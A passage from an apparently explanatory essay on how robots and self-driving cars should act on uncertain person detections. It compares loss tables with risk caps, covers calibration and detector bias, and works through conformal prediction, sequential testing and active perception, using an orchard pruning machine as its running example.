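Waymo did not define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, like an entry in a loss table. If so, the car may have detected the pole correctly and still hit it because the software put too little weight on avoiding it, in which case a more accurate detector would not have helped.

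Waymo also did not explain whether it assigned the score to a class of objects or calculated it for each object. Scoring by class would be risky because objects in the same class can do very different amounts of damage. For example, a classifier might use the label "pole" for both a timber pole and a plastic marker post that bends when a car hits it.

*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The four conditions suggest part of the answer, because in any test where the map showed a hard edge, or where a bin stood beside the pole, the car would have kept clear and the score would have looked harmless. Waymo updated its software to improve the response to poles and added the missing edges to its maps. The map change is more reassuring because it should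 keep the car away from a pole even if the score is wrong.

### Pricing harm or capping it

Chan and colleagues, whose street-scene experiment compared pedestrian-first and passenger-first costs, argue that a designer can't avoid choosing costs, since even the usual labelling rule implies a set of them, and that it is better to choose them openly. They don't claim to know the right numbers. Many people object to a table that counts an injured worker and a lost minute in the same unit, and the researchers acknowledge that some schools of ethics refuse to weigh lives at all.

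The alternative, called chance-constrained planning in robotics, is to cap the probability of harm and then lose as little time as possible within the cap. Caps are already common in safety work. Monfort and Mueller mention that a "safe" impact speed often means one with a 10% risk of serious injury, which was 24 km/h in their sample. The contact limits for robot arms are caps too. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot that is switched off meets the safety requirements perfectly, so a cap always needs a second goal.

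With only two actions, assigning losses to errors and capping the risk of injury can give the same behaviour. Suppose continuing towards a worker injures them one time in five. A cap of 0.02% on the chance of injury per shape then lets the robot continue only if the probability that the shape is a person is at most 0.1%, which is the threshold from the loss table. Whoever sets this cap has in effect decided that one missed person is as bad as 999 unnecessary stops, even if they never wrote down a loss figure.

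The cap and the loss table can lead to different actions once the machine is able to slow down. Suppose slowing injures a worker one time in 100 and each injury counts as a loss of 50,000 units, which reproduces the table's figures of 10,000 for continuing at full speed and 500 for slowing. With a cap of 0.018% on the risk of injury per shape, the machine stops when the probability that the shape is a person is above 1.8%, as before. But it may now continue at full speed when that probability is up to 0.09%, compared with 0.0105% under the loss table.

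When a shape has a 0.05% chance of being a person, the capped machine drives past it at full speed, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. The machine with prices slows down, which reduces the chance to 1 in 200,000 at a cost of about one unit. The capped machine has no reason to slow down, because the risk is already within the cap.

A cap on the total number of injuries avoids this problem. To lose as little time as possible while staying within the cap, the machine should accept delay where each lost second prevents the most harm. This amounts to treating an injury as equal to the same number of lost seconds everywhere. For a fixed mix of shapes, some number of seconds per injury usually gives the same behaviour as the cap.

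The two machines also act differently when the mix of shapes changes. Among the earlier 1,000 shapes, the machine with prices slows only for the 200 doubtful ones, which leads to 0.0216 expected injuries. If a pruning crew arrives and 800 of the shapes become doubtful, it slows for all 800, and expected injuries rise to 0.080. A machine that must keep expected injuries within the original 0.0216 would have to stop for about 590 of the 800.

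This example is also the best reason for a cap. At 1,000 shapes a day, 0.0216 expected injuries means about one injured worker every 46 working days. Few growers would accept that rate, but it is hard to see in a table that contains only 10,000 and 500. At ten cents a unit, the table prices an injury at $5,000, which might be reasonable for a bruise but is certainly too low for a lost hand.

In an emergency, a vehicle may already be so close to someone that braking and swerving both exceed the cap. The cap then gives no basis for choosing between them, but expected cost still ranks them. A designer can combine the two methods by limiting total injuries and assigning injury a cost high enough that the machine slows down whenever doing so has almost no drawback.

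### Who should set the figures

The maker is best placed to measure how often the robot touches someone and how badly its tool injures them. But the maker can't finish the calculation alone. Zanella and colleagues note that under the 2025 standard, only an application can be validated as collaborative, not a robot by itself, since the same arm may hold a sponge or a knife. The operator knows what the robot is holding, how often people are nearby and how much a lost minute costs.

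The operator should not set the value of an injury, because the operator gains from the time saved and the worker takes the risk. The same conflict exists when one company makes, owns and runs the machines, as Waymo does. There is a good case for having a regulator set the value of an injury and the cap on total harm, and require companies to disclose the rest of the table. Otherwise, the public may learn about a damage score only after a crash.

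Workers and bystanders should also have a say, and their views may differ from an average. In *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs*, Suresh and Martínez (2019) plan robot paths with a model of how people judge gambles. One person may give an unlikely loss far more weight than its probability, while another nearly ignores it. Suresh and Martínez had not yet tested the model with users, so it should not be used to set a threshold. But a worker beside a running blade could reasonably want a lower cap than the grower would choose, and bystanders who never agreed to the risk have an even stronger claim to one.

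### How much the thresholds move

All of these figures are uncertain. To show how much an error would matter, the next table multiplies the 10,000 by ten and by one tenth. In the last two rows, the cost of slowing down towards a person also changes by the same factor, as it would if the error were in the value of an injury.

| Continue towards a person | Slow down towards a person | Slows down above | Stops above |
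|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.0105% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.0010% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0011% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.11% | 18% |

Changing only the 10,000 moves the three-action machine's lower threshold by a factor of ten or more and leaves its upper threshold unchanged. For a machine that can only continue or stop, the same change would move the single threshold from 0.1% to 0.01% or 1%. If the value of an injury is wrong, correcting it would move both of the three-action machine's thresholds.

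Error in the official value of a life probably matters less than error in the chance of contact, which could easily be much larger. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* used a central value of $9.1 million and required analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. If the cost of a missed person changed in the same proportion, the two-action threshold would only move between about 0.07% and 0.18%.

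Even a tenfold error often doesn't change the decision. In every row but one, the machine continues past the 800 clear shapes and slows for the 200 doubtful ones. The exception is the row with 100,000 and 5,000, where it stops for the doubtful shapes. However, when only the 10,000 is raised to 100,000, the threshold for slowing is 0.001005%, barely above the clear shapes' probability of 0.001%. If the classifier's figure for those shapes were too low by 1% of its value, the machine should slow for all 800.

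## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Suppose the orchard classifier gives a shape a 0.001% chance of being a person, but 1% of the shapes that get this figure are people. The machine calculates an expected cost of 0.1 for continuing and about 1 for slowing down, so it continues at full speed. The true expected costs are 100 for continuing and 5.99 for slowing down, so the machine's choice adds about 94 units of expected cost for each such shape.

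Overestimating the probability that a shape is a person does far less harm than underestimating it. If the classifier reports 1% where the true frequency is 0.001%, the machine slows down needlessly and loses about 0.9 units. The loss from an underestimate of the same size is about 100 times as large. The maker could try to compensate for underestimates by raising the penalty for continuing towards a person a thousandfold, but the machine would then also slow down for shapes whose probabilities were already correct.

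### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the shapes it gives a 1% chance of being a person, 1% should turn out to be people. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the probabilities are calibrated, the expected-cost rule, which treats them as true, gives the best average result of any method that turns those probabilities into actions, whatever the costs are.

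A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. One that gave every upright shape a 0.2% chance of being a person would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.2% is the base rate. The robot would then slow down for all 1,000 shapes in the earlier example, for a total loss of about 2,000 units instead of 1,278.

To measure a detector's calibration, testers sort its detections into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they work out the share that match a real object, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to bins with more detections:

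ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total.

The expected calibration error can be low even when a machine is dangerous. Suppose a crew is at work, and the classifier again gives 800 shapes a 0.001% chance of being a person and 200 shapes a 1% chance, but now 1% of each group are people. The predictions are right for the 200 shapes and about one percentage point too low for the other 800, so the calibration error is 0.8%. Few testers would complain about that, yet the machine drives at full speed towards eight people. The calibration error adds up differences between predicted and actual rates, while the orchard machine's decision depends on whether a tiny probability is wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand.

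Recent figures for person detectors are well above 0.8%. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports errors of 7.6% and 7.3% for two versions of a detector that listens for pedestrians, and even these figures understate the problem. When the detector reported a pedestrian, it was right only about 18% of the time, far less often than its confidence implied. It was right more often than its confidence implied when it reported no pedestrian, so the two errors cancelled out within the bins. Measured on the probability of a pedestrian alone, the errors were 36.6% and 31.6%. A robot using this detector would mostly be too cautious, but in another detector the same cancellation could hide too much confidence that nobody is there.

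The estimated calibration error also changes fundamentally with the unit of averaging, such as the single detection or the whole image, as *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) shows for detecting tiny people in infrared drone images. In an orchard, averaging over images would give a picture of one trunk as much weight as a picture of a whole crew. A grower comparing two suppliers' calibration errors therefore needs to know what each supplier averaged over.

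### Correcting the probabilities

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, partly because of their training. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk explain in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) that the usual training objective mainly rewards a high probability for the true class and does little to calibrate the others. The probabilities are therefore often extremely high or low.

The best-known remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose that number using labelled data held out from training. In the orchard, a temperature of about 2.5 would turn the faulty 0.001% into the correct 1%. But it would also turn a correct 1% into about 14%, and the machine would stop for shapes where slowing down was enough. Temperature scaling also keeps the shapes in the same order of probability,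 so it can't help the machine tell which of two doubtful shapes is the worker.

Engineers can instead build calibration into the training. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, cites a systematic comparison in which Kuzucu and colleagues found that well-designed corrections after training can work better than calibration during training. This is useful for robot makers, who often buy detectors already trained.

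In older work, Grimmett and colleagues wanted more than agreement on average. They wanted classifiers to be uncertain whenever they were wrong, a property they called introspection. In the correction to their paper, they simulated two classifiers that each made a mistake a quarter of the time. One made mistakes at every level of confidence, and the other only when its probability was near 50%. For every miss penalty used in their earlier stop-or-go comparison, the second classifier's penalty was no higher than the first's.

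None of the seven real classifiers tested was that good, and none consistently avoided catastrophic decisions on traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. The random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, avoided serious mistakes only because all its predictions were uncertain. These experiments were done before deep networks were common in robots, so they are weak evidence of how current detectors compare. The simulation is still a good reason not to choose a classifier by its accuracy alone.

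### How much evidence a small probability needs

The orchard machine may keep its speed only when the chance of a person is below 0.0105%. To check whether the chance is that low, the maker could collect shapes that the classifier gave the same low score and have someone identify each one. If the true chance of a person is p, the probability of finding no people among n independent shapes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A maker who finds no people among n shapes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/n.

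| Claim about the chance of a person | Shapes needed if none is a person | Shapes needed if one is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8% (no need to stop) | 170 | 260 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.0105% (no need to slow down) | 28,500 | 45,000 |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 474,000 |

The calculation requires 28,500 independent shapes. At 7.5 images a second, a camera records that many images in just over an hour, but most show the same trunk as the image before. If the machine meets 800 clear shapes a day, collecting 28,500 takes 36 working days. The reviewers checking the recordings will also overlook someone now and then. If they find only 80% of the people, the maker needs about 35,600 shapes.

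Even a classifier that is good enough will probably fail this test. Suppose the true chance is 0.005%, less than half the threshold. The 28,500 shapes would then include 1.4 people on average, and the maker would have only about a one in four chance of finding none.

Staging the people takes far fewer recordings. Instead of waiting for workers to turn up among the branches, the maker can ask volunteers to stand, crouch and climb in the trees, and count how many of them get the "clear" score. By Bayes' rule,

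P(person | clear score) = base rate × P(clear score | person) / P(clear score)

People make up 0.2% of shapes, and 80% of all shapes get the clear score. The probability that a shape with the clear score is a person is therefore below 0.0105%, as long as no more than 4.2% of people get that score. A test of about 70 people in varied places and poses would support the 4.2% limit with 95% confidence if none of them got the clear score.

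That saving depends on knowing the base rate, and the orchard's estimate came from only two people. The true rate could plausibly be 0.63%, in which case the maker would need about 220 volunteers. The volunteers also have to look like real workers, because someone who has been told where to stand may be easier to see than a picker reaching for an apple.

Until the maker has this evidence, the safest course is to stop the software from using any probability lower than the data support. With 3,000 clear shapes and no person among them, the lowest usable figure would be 0.1%, so the machine would slow down for every shape. If the 0.001% figure is right, slowing down every time would add about 720 units of loss per 1,000 shapes compared with using that figure. Looking at a shape several times may also help, if the errors are not the same each time.

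### People the detector never outlines

None of these methods can help a person whom the detector never outlines.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Even when they kept every box, however low its confidence, the detectors missed between 1.2% and 15.1% of the pedestrians, with an average of 6.8%. Some of the missed pedestrians had a box near them, but it fitted them too poorly to count as a detection. When the researchers discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.25, the average miss rate rose to 22.5%.

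The first of those averages is more worrying for the orchard machine. A planner that receives the probabilities can still act on a person with a low score, but not on a person the detector fails to outline. Suppose the orchard detector misses 5% of people. It then misses about 0.1 people for every two it outlines, and the machine continues towards those it misses at full speed. This adds about 1,000 units per 1,000 shapes, almost as much as the 1,278 units for all the shapes it outlines.

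Riedlinger and colleagues try to close this gap by giving a probability to empty space. Their network estimates, for every pixel, how densely the centres of objects are likely to lie there. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of objects in it, Λ, and the chance that the region contains at least one is

P(at least one object) = 1 − e^(−Λ)

If the expected number of people in the strip ahead is 0.02, the chance that somebody is there is about 2%, and the orchard machine should stop even though the detector has outlined nothing.

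In reported tests on street scenes, indoor robot data and drone images, the method's probabilities for regions were well calibrated, and it detected objects about as well as standard detectors. It can't detect a worker completely hidden by leaves, because the image contains no trace of him. At best, it can learn how often people are present in similar-looking foliage, which is still more useful to a planner than treating the foliage as empty.

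### Objects missing from the training data

A typical classifier divides 100% between the classes on its list. If the list is "person", "branch" and "post", it must divide the 100% between those three for a worker carrying a ladder wrapped in netting, even if nothing like him appeared in the training data. It can give a wrong class a very high probability. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) lists as a limitation that such classifiers can assign high confidence to mobility aids unlike any they were trained on.

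Grimmett and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem with road signs. They trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries, and all seven classified all 400 test signs correctly. They then tested the classifiers on five other kinds of sign. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even split between the two known signs).

The LogitBoost classifier had an average uncertainty between 0.008 and 0.059 for the unknown signs, which is roughly equivalent to giving one of the two signs it was trained on a probability above 99%. The Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many models that fit the training data, had averages between 0.54 and 0.93. An uncertainty of 0.54 is equivalent to a split of about 88% to 12%. If a robot got that split for "branch" and "person", the 12% chance of a person would be more than enough reason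 to stop.

The perfect score on the 400 familiar signs did not reveal this. A calibration test has the same weakness if its test data also lacks the unfamiliar objects.

One response is to check separately whether an object resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the planner can ignore the classifier and fall back on the base rate. In the orchard, the planner would then treat the shape as having at least a 0.2% chance of being a person, so the machine would slow down. But such a check can fail too. The road sign that confused the classifiers most was a 70 km/h limit, probably because it looks like the lorry sign. Unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones are the hardest to flag, and a worker with an arm up among the branches may be one of them.

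### Groups that detectors miss more often

Average figures can also hide large differences between people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared miss rates for pedestrians in different poses and with different parts of the body hidden. The table gives the average miss rates over their eight detectors, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Pedestrians with | Compared with | Difference in miss rate, in percentage points |
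|---|---|---|
| A hidden ankle, knee or hip | The same joint visible | +21.1 |
| A hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder | The same joint visible | +12.2 |
| A hidden eye, ear or nose | The same feature visible | +4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | +6.8 |
| Straight arms | A sharply bent elbow | +4.9 |
| A side view | A view from behind | +6.3 |

Undergrowth in an orchard hides workers' legs, and a worker who stands still to cut or pick often has their legs together. Both conditions raised the miss rate. The figures don't transfer directly to orchards, because leaves hide people differently from the cars and other pedestrians on a street. Someone with a hidden knee probably has other hidden joints too, so the 21.1 points are not the effect of the knee alone. The differences were much smaller for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, which missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall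 and about six or seven percentage points more when an ankle was hidden. The study did not measure crouching people separately.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a test of eight pedestrian detectors, also found significant bias, particularly against children. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), studies of child detection confirm that children are harder to detect. This problem matters on farms where families live or visitors pick their own fruit, as well as on city streets.

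Much less is known about wheelchair users. The widely used road datasets don't label them separately from other pedestrians (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026, *PMMA*), so a test on those data can't give a miss rate for them. *PMMA* presents a dataset of over 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park in Montréal. The best of the seven detectors trained on it had a mean average precision of 49.5%. That score depends on choosing the right category out of nine and placing the box accurately, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed half the people. The people in the images were all graduate students who volunteered to act as users of mobility aids, and they may move and sit differently from people who depend on the aids.

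Well-calibrated probabilities can be unsafe if the classifier misses people more often in some situations than in others. Suppose the orchard classifier gives each of 100,000 shapes a 0.01% chance of being a person, and ten of them are people. The classifier is calibrated, and the machine may continue past all of them. But suppose five of the ten people are among 1,000 shapes that are low and half covered by leaves. The true chance that one of these shapes is a person is 0.5%, so the expected loss is 50 for continuing past it and 3.5 for slowing down.

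Testers can find such a group by checking calibration separately for low shapes, small shapes or shapes in one part of the image, but this takes a lot of data. To support "below 0.0105%" for low shapes alone, the maker needs 28,500 of them, and as many again for every other group. The planner also has to recognise the group. It can measure that a shape is 80 centimetres tall, but it can't apply a special rule for children if the classifier has labelled the child a stump.

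### Replacing the probability with a set of classes

Conformal prediction does not require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. It uses them only as scores for building a set of possible classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. For example, the maker might want the set to contain the true class 90% of the time and have nine labelled shapes that were not used in training.

1. For each shape, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true class from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that shape.
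2. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95.
3. Take the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of shapes and ε is the allowed error rate. Here that is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is 0.95.
4. For a new shape, include every class whose score would be at most 0.95. This means every class with a probability of at least 5%.

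A shape with a 10% chance of being a person gets the set {person, branch}. One with a 1% chance gets {branch}.

The method works because a new shape sampled in the same way as the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places when they are ranked by score. So nine times out of ten, its score is no higher than the highest of the nine, even if the classifier is inaccurate.

The maker would need the score at position 10 to be right 95% of the time, but there are only nine scores, so the only safe answer is a set containing every class. An error rate of 0.0105% requires at least 9,500 labelled shapes, so conformal prediction doesn't remove the difficulty with small probabilities.

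The problem is worse in the orchard, where people are so rare that a system that always output {branch}, as detector A did, would satisfy a 99% guarantee while missing every worker. To avoid this, the maker can calibrate on people alone. With 99 recorded people and an allowed error rate of 1%, the set includes "person" whenever the classifier's probability for "person" is at least as high as the lowest it gave for any of the 99. If that lowest probability was 0.3%, the 200 doubtful shapes get {person, branch} and the 800 clear ones get {branch}.

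The planner then needs a rule for choosing an action when given a set of possible classes. One cautious rule is to find each action's worst outcome across the classes in the set, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Set | Worst cost of continuing | Worst cost of slowing down | Worst cost of stopping | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {branch} | 0 | 1 | 10 | Continue |
| {person, branch} | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | Stop |
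| {person} | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | Stop |

Kiyani and colleagues proved that this is the best rule in the worst case if the only guarantee is that the planner's sets contain the true class at the stated rate. They also developed a method, Risk-Averse Calibration, that considers how bad each mistake would be when it builds the sets. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, it gave better outcomes than other conformal methods at the same level of safety. They did not test it on robots.

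With the orchard's costs, the machine never just slows down under this rule. It stops for all 200 doubtful shapes, and the total cost for the 1,000 shapes is about 2,080 units, compared with 1,278 under the expected-cost rule. That is about 800 units more, but the machine doesn't need to know whether a doubtful shape has a 0.5% or a 5% chance of being a person.

A "risk-averse" planner can also be less cautious than an ordinary one if its tolerance is too generous. Kiyani and colleagues aim for a result that holds with high probability, for example a cost that stays below some level in 99% of cases. How bad the other 1% is doesn't count. If a shape has a 0.5% chance of being a person, continuing has no cost in 99.5% of cases, so a planner with a 1% tolerance would see no reason to slow down. Under the expected-cost rule, continuing has a cost of 50, so the robot slows down. To match the orchard's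 lower threshold, the tolerance would again have to be about 0.0105%.

### A walking robot that enlarges its obstacles

Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive with Confidence*, applied conformal prediction to a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. Their prediction sets contain positions instead of classes. An off-the-shelf detector draws boxes around the obstacles, and the method enlarges every box by a fixed margin so that the real obstacle is very likely to be inside.

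To find the margin, they simulated 400 rooms, each eight metres square with one to five chairs. For each room, they found the smallest margin that made the boxes cover the chairs from all 400 sampled robot states. They then sorted the 400 margins and chose one large enough to keep errors to at most 15% of new rooms. The result was about 75 centimetres.

Covering the worst viewpoint in each room is clever because a robot's path determines what it sees, and a detector that works well from the doorway may fail from behind a chair. A comparison method that allowed for the average error over viewpoints gave a margin of only five centimetres.

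Boxes this large could easily block the way, so the robot keeps as "occupied" only the area that every box so far has covered. The obstacles on its map therefore shrink as it walks. It plans its path only through space it has established to be free.

On the real robot, the margin was 73 centimetres. In 30 layouts of real chairs, at an average of 0.4 metres per second, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, while with the comparison method it hit a chair in half. In 15 new layouts at 1.5 metres per second, it collided in 20% of trials, compared with 66.7% for the other method, and reached its goal in 53.3%, compared with 33.3%. Three collisions in 15 trials is above the promised maximum of 15%, but a true rate of exactly 15% would still produce three or more about 40% of the time.

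These are good results for the method, since the one it was compared with used the same kind of detector and differed mainly in how it chose the margin. But an error in 15% of rooms would be unacceptable for a machine with a blade. The chairs also stood still, and Mei and colleagues list moving obstacles as future work.

The guarantee is also an average over all the rooms the robot might enter. It can hold overall while failing in nearly every room of a rare kind, such as rooms with glass tables. Likewise, a guarantee to include "person" for 99% of workers in the orchard can hold even if the robot misses every worker who crouches, as long as fewer than one in 100 do.

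The true rate also depends on which people happen to be in the calibration data. With only 99 recorded people, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true rate below 97% instead of 99%. Mei and colleagues therefore choose a stricter threshold, so that their guarantee holds for 99 out of 100 calibration sets. In the orchard, 95% confidence in a true rate of at least 99% would take about 300 recorded people, by the same rule of three as before.

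More recordings don't help if they come from the wrong conditions. Suppose the maker films all 300 people in winter, when the trees are bare, and the grower uses the machine in July. A worker half covered by leaves may get a lower probability than any of the 300, in which case his set will be {branch}. Nothing in the software would show that the guarantee no longer applied. The maker would have to film people again with the trees in full leaf, and until then the machine should treat every upright shape in July as a possible person.

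## Slowing down and looking again

When the orchard machine slows down for a doubtful shape, a collision would do less harm, and the camera takes more images before the machine arrives. At 7.5 images a second, the camera takes 15 images over two metres if the machine moves at one metre per second, and 30 if it moves at half that speed. The extra images are useful if they can change what the machine does next. For example, they may show a worker it should stop for or a branch it can pass at full speed.

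The loss table does not yet include this benefit. Its loss of 500 for slowing down near a person is based on the machine passing slowly whatever the later images show.

### What one more look is worth

Suppose a shape has a 1% chance of being a person, and the machine can take one more look before choosing an action. On that look, it correctly reports "person" for 90% of people and wrongly reports it for 5% of branches. The table covers 10,000 such shapes, 100 of them people.

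| Result of the look | People | Branches | Chance of a person | Best action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | Stop | 5,850 |
| "Branch" | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% | Slow down | 14,405 |

The total loss is 20,255, or about 2.03 per shape. Without the look, the machine would slow down for all 10,000 shapes, with a loss of 5.99 each. The look therefore reduces the loss by about 4 units per shape, mostly because the machine now stops for 90 of the 100 people instead of passing them slowly. It is worth taking if the look itself adds a loss smaller than that. At the earlier rate of six seconds to a unit, it could last up to 24 seconds.

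The same look is worth much more for some shapes than for others.

| Chance of a person before the look | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.2% | 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 5.99 | 2.03 | 3.96 |
| 1.8% | 10.00 | 2.49 | 7.51 |
| 5% | 10.00 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| 30% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

Looking again helps most when the chance of a person is 1.8%, where slowing down and stopping are equally good choices. At 30% it doesn't help, because the robot would stop even after a "branch" result, which still leaves a 4% chance of a person. A robot that looked wherever it was most uncertain would mostly look at shapes near 50%, where one look of this quality can't change its action.

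### Looks that repeat the same mistake

These savings depend on errors in the second look being independent of errors in the first. If the classifier processes the same image twice, it gives the same answer. A second image taken a seventh of a second later helps little if the same leaves still cover the worker's head and shoulders.

Suppose every worker among these shapes is hidden in this way, so that the second look reports "person" for them only as often as for a branch, 5% of the time. The chance of a person then stays at 1% whatever the result, and the machine slows down. The expected loss is still 5.99, so the second look doesn't help. If only half of the workers are hidden like this, the look reduces the expected loss by about 1.9 units instead of 4.

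The greater danger is that the software treats such looks as independent. Three "branch" results in a row, which the camera could produce in less than half a second, would then lower its estimate that the shape is a person from 1% to about 0.001%. The machine would return to full speed beside a shape that still has a 1% chance of being a person, at an expected loss of 100. If half of the workers are in the blind spot, even a thousand "branch" results should not lower the estimate below about 0.5%.

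The maker can measure the overlap by filming volunteers in the trees and counting how many of the people missed in one image are also missed in the next. If nearly all are, the machine has to change something between looks, such as its position or sensor.

### Adding up the evidence

A machine that can take several looks needs a rule for when to stop looking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s, now known as sequential testing. The machine updates the odds of a person after every look and carries on until they cross an upper or a lower bound. The update is

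new odds = old odds × P(result | person) / P(result | branch)

With the figures above, a "person" result multiplies the odds of a person by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a "branch" result divides them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Wald's original test derives the bounds from the error rates the designer will accept, but they can also be calculated from a loss table. For the orchard machine, the simplest bounds are the two action thresholds, so it returns to full speed when the probability of a person falls below 0.0105% and stops when it rises above 1.8%.

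| Results so far | Chance of a person | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Goes slowly and looks again |
| "Person" | 15.4% | Stops |
| "Branch" | 0.11% | Goes slowly and looks again |
| "Branch" twice | 0.0112% | Goes slowly and looks again |
| "Branch" three times | 0.0012% | Returns to full speed |
| "Branch" twice, then "person" | 0.20% | Goes slowly and looks again |

If the looks are independent, the robot will classify about 86% of branches as "branch" three times in a row, compared with one person in 1,000. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average, if the looks are independent and equally informative.

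The bounds should be further apart when the robot loses little by looking again. At the 1.8% threshold, another look saves about 7.5 units, so a robot that can look again safely and lose less than that should do so before committing to a stop.

### Stopping distance as a deadline

A moving machine can't go on looking indefinitely, because it must leave itself room to stop. Its stopping distance is

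d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose the orchard machine has a delay of half a second and brakes at 1 m/s². At one metre per second it needs 0.5 metres for the delay and 0.5 metres for braking, so it must decide at least one metre before its cutter reaches the shape.

If the detector first outlines the shape three metres ahead, the robot can travel two metres before it must brake, and it takes 15 images in that distance. At half the speed, it needs only 0.375 metres to stop, so it can travel 2.625 metres before braking and takes 39 images. The last images are also taken much closer to the shape, which usually makes a person easier to recognise.

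At the deadline, the machine has to act on its current probability estimate. The loss of 10 that the table gives for stopping applies only until then. If the machine were travelling at full speed half a metre from a worker, it would reach the worker just as its brakes began to act, so the loss from stopping would be nearly as large as the loss from continuing. Slowing down early lets the machine get closer to the shape before it has to decide, so it is often the right choice even when the machine will probably have to stop later.

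### Planning several looks ahead

A machine can stop looking too soon if it values only one look at a time. After one "branch" result, the chance of a person is 0.11%. A second look is then worth only about 0.02 units, because the machine would almost certainly slow down whatever the result. But two more looks together are worth about 1.2 units, since two "branch" results would let it return to full speed. If each look subtracts 0.1 units, the machine should take both, even though one alone would not be worth taking.

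Planning under partial observation generalises this calculation. The planner keeps a probability for every possible state of the world, called its belief, and compares whole sequences of actions and looks. For each possible action it computes

cost now + Σ P(observation) × lowest expected cost from the updated belief

and chooses the action with the smallest total. The state can include whether the shape is a person, where they are going and how far away the machine is. The stopping deadline then needs no separate rule, because the cost of a late stop is already in the calculation. The drawback is that the number of possible sequences grows very quickly, so real planners have to approximate.

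### Moving to see better

A planner of this kind may choose a movement purely for the view it will give, which researchers call active perception. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, applies a strict test: the system must choose the action partly for the evidence it should provide, and the new observation must influence a later decision. A robot that moves around a trunk to find out whether someone is behind it qualifies, but one that happens to get a better view while following its route doesn't. The robot could also zoom in, change the exposure, switch to another sensor or push a branch aside.

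Li and colleagues warn that the most informative viewpoint may be unreachable or unsafe, or may require too many resources. They also point out that a robot's success at its task doesn't prove that choosing its views helped. A fair test would compare it with a robot that uses a simpler strategy, such as always taking the same extra views. In the orchard, the test could compare it with a machine that only slows down.

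da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026), in *When to Make a Decision*, address the question of when a robot has looked enough. Their example is a robot that has to collect all the mugs in a room. It can see two on a table, but a vase blocks part of the view and there may be more in a closet. It can explore, inspect or move an object, ask the user, or start the task. The plan is to compare the ways of gathering information by how much uncertainty each should remove, what it costs and what risk it carries.

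Da Silva Barros and colleagues have not yet built or tested their proposed system, so they haven't shown that the approach works. Their robot would act once its confidence exceeds a set threshold. That rule would need to change for a machine with a blade, because being 99% sure that a shape is a branch is far from enough to justify full speed in the orchard. They also report that an earlier robot that balanced exploring against grasping could get stuck switching between targets, and that an earlier method that steered towards better views took longer paths than necessary.

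Approaching a shape to see whether it is a person adds a risk that searching for a mug doesn't have. Suppose moving closer gives the look described above, and the approach has an expected loss of 300 if the shape is a person. At a 1% chance of a person, the approach adds 3 units of expected loss and the look removes 3.96, so approaching is just worthwhile. At 5%, the approach adds 15 and the look removes only 5.67. The more likely the shape is to be a person, the harder it is to justify approaching it.

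The pruning robot described at the start has its camera and cutter on the same arm, so it can't bring the camera closer without bringing the cutter closer too. A machine like this should switch off the cutter before moving closer, or view the shape from the side without reducing the distance. A second camera on the base would avoid the problem, though it might see less.

### The Tempe crash

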